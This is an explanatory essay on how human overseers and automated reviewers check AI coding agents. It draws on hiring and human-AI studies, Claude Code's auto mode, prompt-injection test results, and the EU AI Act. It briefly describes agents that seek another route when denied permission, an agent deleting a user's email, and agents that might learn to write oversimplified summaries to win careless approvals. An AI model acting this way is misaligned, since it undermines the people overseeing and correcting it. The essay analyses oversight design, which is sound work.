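Planted tests, practice and protection from blame may make an overseer more willing to stop an agent, but that only helps if she stops the right actions. Research on hiring suggests that people who overrule a machine more often can do worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to similar low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whoever they preferred.

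Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a lower test rating over one with a higher rating. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

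This was not an experiment, and the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. To check for this, the researchers compared green applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month with the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The yellow applicants did not stay longer. Some exceptions were probably still wise, so the study doesn't show that firms should forbid them all.

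Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a similar problem across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

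| Experimental results | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating content | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Separate subtasks assigned in advance | +0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87) |

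In one experiment, an AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People alone spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People alone classified the birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

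Spotting a dangerous command seems to be more like spotting fake reviews, since Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, while testers refused 13.6%. Knowing what the user wants is more like the bird task, because the user usually knows this better than the software does. The comparison is loose, because these experiments mostly measured average performance, while an overseer's main job is to catch rare, serious errors.

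### Adding a stop and lifting one

An overseer who works alongside an automated reviewer could have two separate powers. She could stop an action that the reviewer would allow, or allow an action that it would block. The arguments for taking away the first power are very different from those for taking away the second.

An overseer who can only add stops can't let any extra harm through, but she may waste time and refuse acceptable work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer blocks 89% of them, letting 1.1 through. Anthropic's testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 5%. At that rate, an overseer would stop about 0.06 more harmful actions per 1,000 actions. If she also refused 3% of the 990 acceptable actions, and each refusal cost $5, the needless stops would cost about $150. Checking every action would be worthwhile only if a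 harmful action cost more than about $2,600, even before counting her reading time.

Letting an overseer lift a block is more dangerous than letting her stop an agent. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked (85%), so letting them overrule the reviewer would have removed most of the protection. They did not know that a reviewer had objected, and a warning might have made them more careful. Even so, the evidence supports limiting an overseer's power to approve much more than limiting her power to stop.

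Claude Code's auto mode takes some decisions away from the user. Anthropic designed the mode's reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Auto mode also suspends permission rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything unreviewed.

### The case for automated review

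The best evidence for automated review is still the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also supports it, but is much weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically reviewed ones. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

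Looking only at flagged sessions can make two equally safe modes appear to differ. Suppose the manual and automatic modes each had 100,000 sessions, including 63 that involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The sample also covers only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

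Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode. When the agent is working on live infrastructure, he switches modes and checks each step by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions would include more opportunities for serious damage, and the comparison would make automated review look better than it is.

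Tests with deliberate attacks avoid this problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. A reviewer's effect is clearer in the results for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its actions.

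These results don't show how often either reviewer blocks acceptable work. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, but it did not report how many of those blocks were justified.

### When the reviewer gives the decision back

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The two limits probably detect different situations. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable actions at random, the chance of it blocking three given acceptable actions in a row would be one in a million, so three blocks in a row would usually mean that the agent keeps trying something the reviewer doesn't allow. But an agent doing nothing wrong would collect twenty blocks in about 2,000 actions, so the second limit may partly detect long sessions.

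Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, describes this kind of persistence in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026). An agent asked to upgrade a database can fixate on deleting and recreating it. If it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. He says that explaining why the action would cause harm works much better.

The fallback would pass an agent like this to a user who may not have read an approval prompt for weeks. If she behaved like Anthropic's testers, she would probably approve what the reviewer had blocked. To make the fallback safer, the prompt could list the blocked actions with the reviewer's reasons, so she would know the request was not routine.

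On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published figures come only from Claude Code. People use the other apps for different work, and a reviewer that is good at recognising destructive commands may be worse at recognising emails the user would not want to send.

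### Amazon's alternative

Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do it well at first, then adequately, and soon poorly. Amazon instead holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved each step. Every agent has its own identity in the activity logs, and layers of rules limit what it can do. Making the deployer responsible should increase s, the share of the loss she feels, in the formula for an overseer's threshold, but it doesn't help her recognise a harmful action.

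*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is less dismissive of human approval. It recommends that people decide on high-consequence operations, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable live data, but not on routine ones. It also recommends starting with fixed limits outside the language model, because an attacker who persuades the model to ignore its instructions still can't make it do anything it lacks permission to do. Anthropic's reviewer relies on a classifier's judgement, so it can handle cases that no fixed rule covers, but it can also misjudge them.

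AWS suggests that agents earn more autonomy for one type of operation at a time. A company would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Agreement between agent and person is poor evidence of safety, because an overseer who approves everything always agrees. Outcomes are better evidence, but a company needs many of them. If n actions of the same kind cause no harm, the 95% upper limit on the chance of harm is roughly 3/n. To show that this chance is below the threshold c/L, the company needs about

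n = 3L/c

harmless actions. With a $5 stop and a $1,000 loss, that is 600 actions. If a harmful action would lose $100,000, it is 60,000. The company would also have to notice every harm, and an update to the model could make the earlier record irrelevant.

### The case for rebuilding oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that overseers perform badly but blame how companies build and deploy agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because someone who mostly watches an agent gets less practice at the work and loses track of the situation, so they are least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

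Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe how the problem could reinforce itself, a possibility they do not measure. Tired users approve plans that are easy to skim, and companies can train agents on users' approvals. An agent trained this way could learn to write confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make careful checking harder and lead to more careless approvals.

Their remedies include adding friction at important moments, planting errors, rotating overseers between tasks, and having them regularly practice the work without AI. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. A programmer using a coding agent lacks this separation, because she wants the task finished and is also the person who has to interrupt it.

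There is evidence that better design can help. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45% of harmful proposals after reading a short description and 76% when the prompt stated the consequence. But half of all the proposals were harmful, and each person saw only twelve. Other remedies have had mixed results. Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, and breaks did not improve baggage screeners' detection. Nobody has tested these remedies combined against an automated reviewer.

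Like Anthropic, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automated checks for anything that needs no human judgement. They differ mainly in what they want the overseer to do with the rest of her time. If automated review leaves her with nothing to practise on, she may become useless as a fallback, but answering "yes" to hundreds of prompts is poor practice too.

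### Can a human overseer make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green raises a different objection, that requiring oversight can protect the institutions behind a flawed system. Of the 41 policy documents he reviewed, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input.

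Green argues that most evidence contradicts these policies' assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and detained more people as a result. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

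If people can't correct an algorithm, a rule that puts them in charge creates a false sense of security and reduces the pressure on the algorithm's vendors and the officials who chose it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for instance, allowed judges to use a risk score it acknowledged was imperfect, on the grounds that they could use their discretion. An approval prompt can work the same way for an AI company, which can point out that the user said yes. AWS similarly warns that asking for too many approvals shifts liability to people who were bound to fail.

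Green's argument is a reason to demand proof that oversight works before relying on it to justify a system. But a company could also use an automated reviewer to reassure people about an unsafe agent, so the argument doesn't support preferring automated review by default.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on the human overseer. Article 14 requires providers to let overseers override and stop high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the oversight measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and decide not to use the system.

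On automation bias, the article only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is also a weak remedy. When Skitka taught students about automation bias, they followed bad advice less often but missed as many unannounced events as before.

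Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. As worded, an agent with an automated reviewer could comply if people could still supervise the agent effectively and stop it. The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match may do the most damage.

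The European Union's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament reported that, as of October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance, which covers quality management.

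Most coding agents would probably fall outside these rules, because ordinary programming is not a listed high-risk use. Software that rates job applicants, like the test Hoffman and colleagues studied, would probably be covered. Its provider would have to let managers overrule it, although the managers in that study seem to have used this power badly.

### Regulating the interface

Lawmakers could specify the controls that every agent must offer, as some countries already require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that regulators could require:

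- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent and taking over
- a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on sensitive sites
- rules that users can set for when the agent needs approval
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display showing that the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still secure

Companies already have commercial reasons to offer some of these features, so Feng and colleagues would start with the ones companies have least reason to offer, such as a display of the sandbox's condition. They also want outside evaluators to check that each feature works, and researchers to test its effect on users. A legal requirement would prevent a company from removing a safety control after finding that users click through faster without it.

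The evidence for the six features is uneven. The case for interruption controls is strong, since Summer Yue had to run to another computer to stop an agent from deleting her email. But people who wrote their own permission rules let more overstepping actions through than people who approved each action, and a redesigned record of an agent's work made people more confident when they had missed errors. Feng and colleagues warn that watching doesn't guarantee attention. A regulator can easily check whether a feature exists, but requiring one that makes overseers perform worse would be a mistake. For a stop control, the regulator could set a standard for results, such as how quickly the agent must halt after a command from the user's phone.

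### Who should decide what?

The simplest way to divide the work is by whether an action can be undone. Automated review can handle reversible actions, and people can check the results later. Only a small share of agent actions seem to be irreversible, so asking people about those need not produce many prompts. The weakness of this approach is that people can't undo a mistake until they notice it.

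Assigning high-stakes actions to the overseer puts her time where it can prevent the largest losses. In the earlier calculation, her extra check was worthwhile only when a harmful action would cost more than about $2,600. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. But higher stakes don't make an overseer better at recognising harm, so this review is most useful if the automated reviewer can still block a change the user approves.

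Neither basis works for questions of preference. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro lets auto mode handle all his coding, but he reads each review the agent writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want the agent to speak for him. A review or message may be harmless by any standard a classifier could apply, but only the sender knows whether he wants to send it.

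The overseer's preferences matter less when someone else would bear the loss. For example, a user might approve sending customers' records to an outside company, but the customers have not agreed to it. Rules that her employer sets in advance are a better safeguard, and Anthropic lets organisations add bans that apply even when a user asks for the action. The table suggests how these considerations might combine.

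| Decision | Who should make it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | Automated reviewer | Frequent and usually harmless |
| Edit files that have a backup | Automated reviewer, with a later check by the overseer | Reversible if somebody notices |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | User | Depends on what she wants |
| Send a message in the user's name | User | Speaks for her and is hard to take back |
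| Send customer records outside the company | Employer, through a rule set in advance | Others bear the loss |
| Permanently delete a live database | Overseer and automated reviewer, either of whom can block it | Very high stakes |
| Halt the agent | Overseer, at any time | A needless halt usually costs little |

The last row has exceptions. Overriding a recommendation for release may look cautious, but it keeps the defendant in jail. Taking away an overseer's power to intervene makes sense when her interventions can seriously harm others and records show that they make outcomes worse. For most AI agents, a needless halt wastes some time and work, and there is no comparable evidence that users' halts do more harm than good.

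Many decisions depend on both a preference and a fact. In the invoice example, the user decided that the auditor should receive only totals, and no software could have made that choice for her. But software can often check more reliably than she can whether `report.csv` contains raw rows. She could set the restriction once, let the software compare each outgoing file with it, and decide again only if the software could not tell what a file contained.
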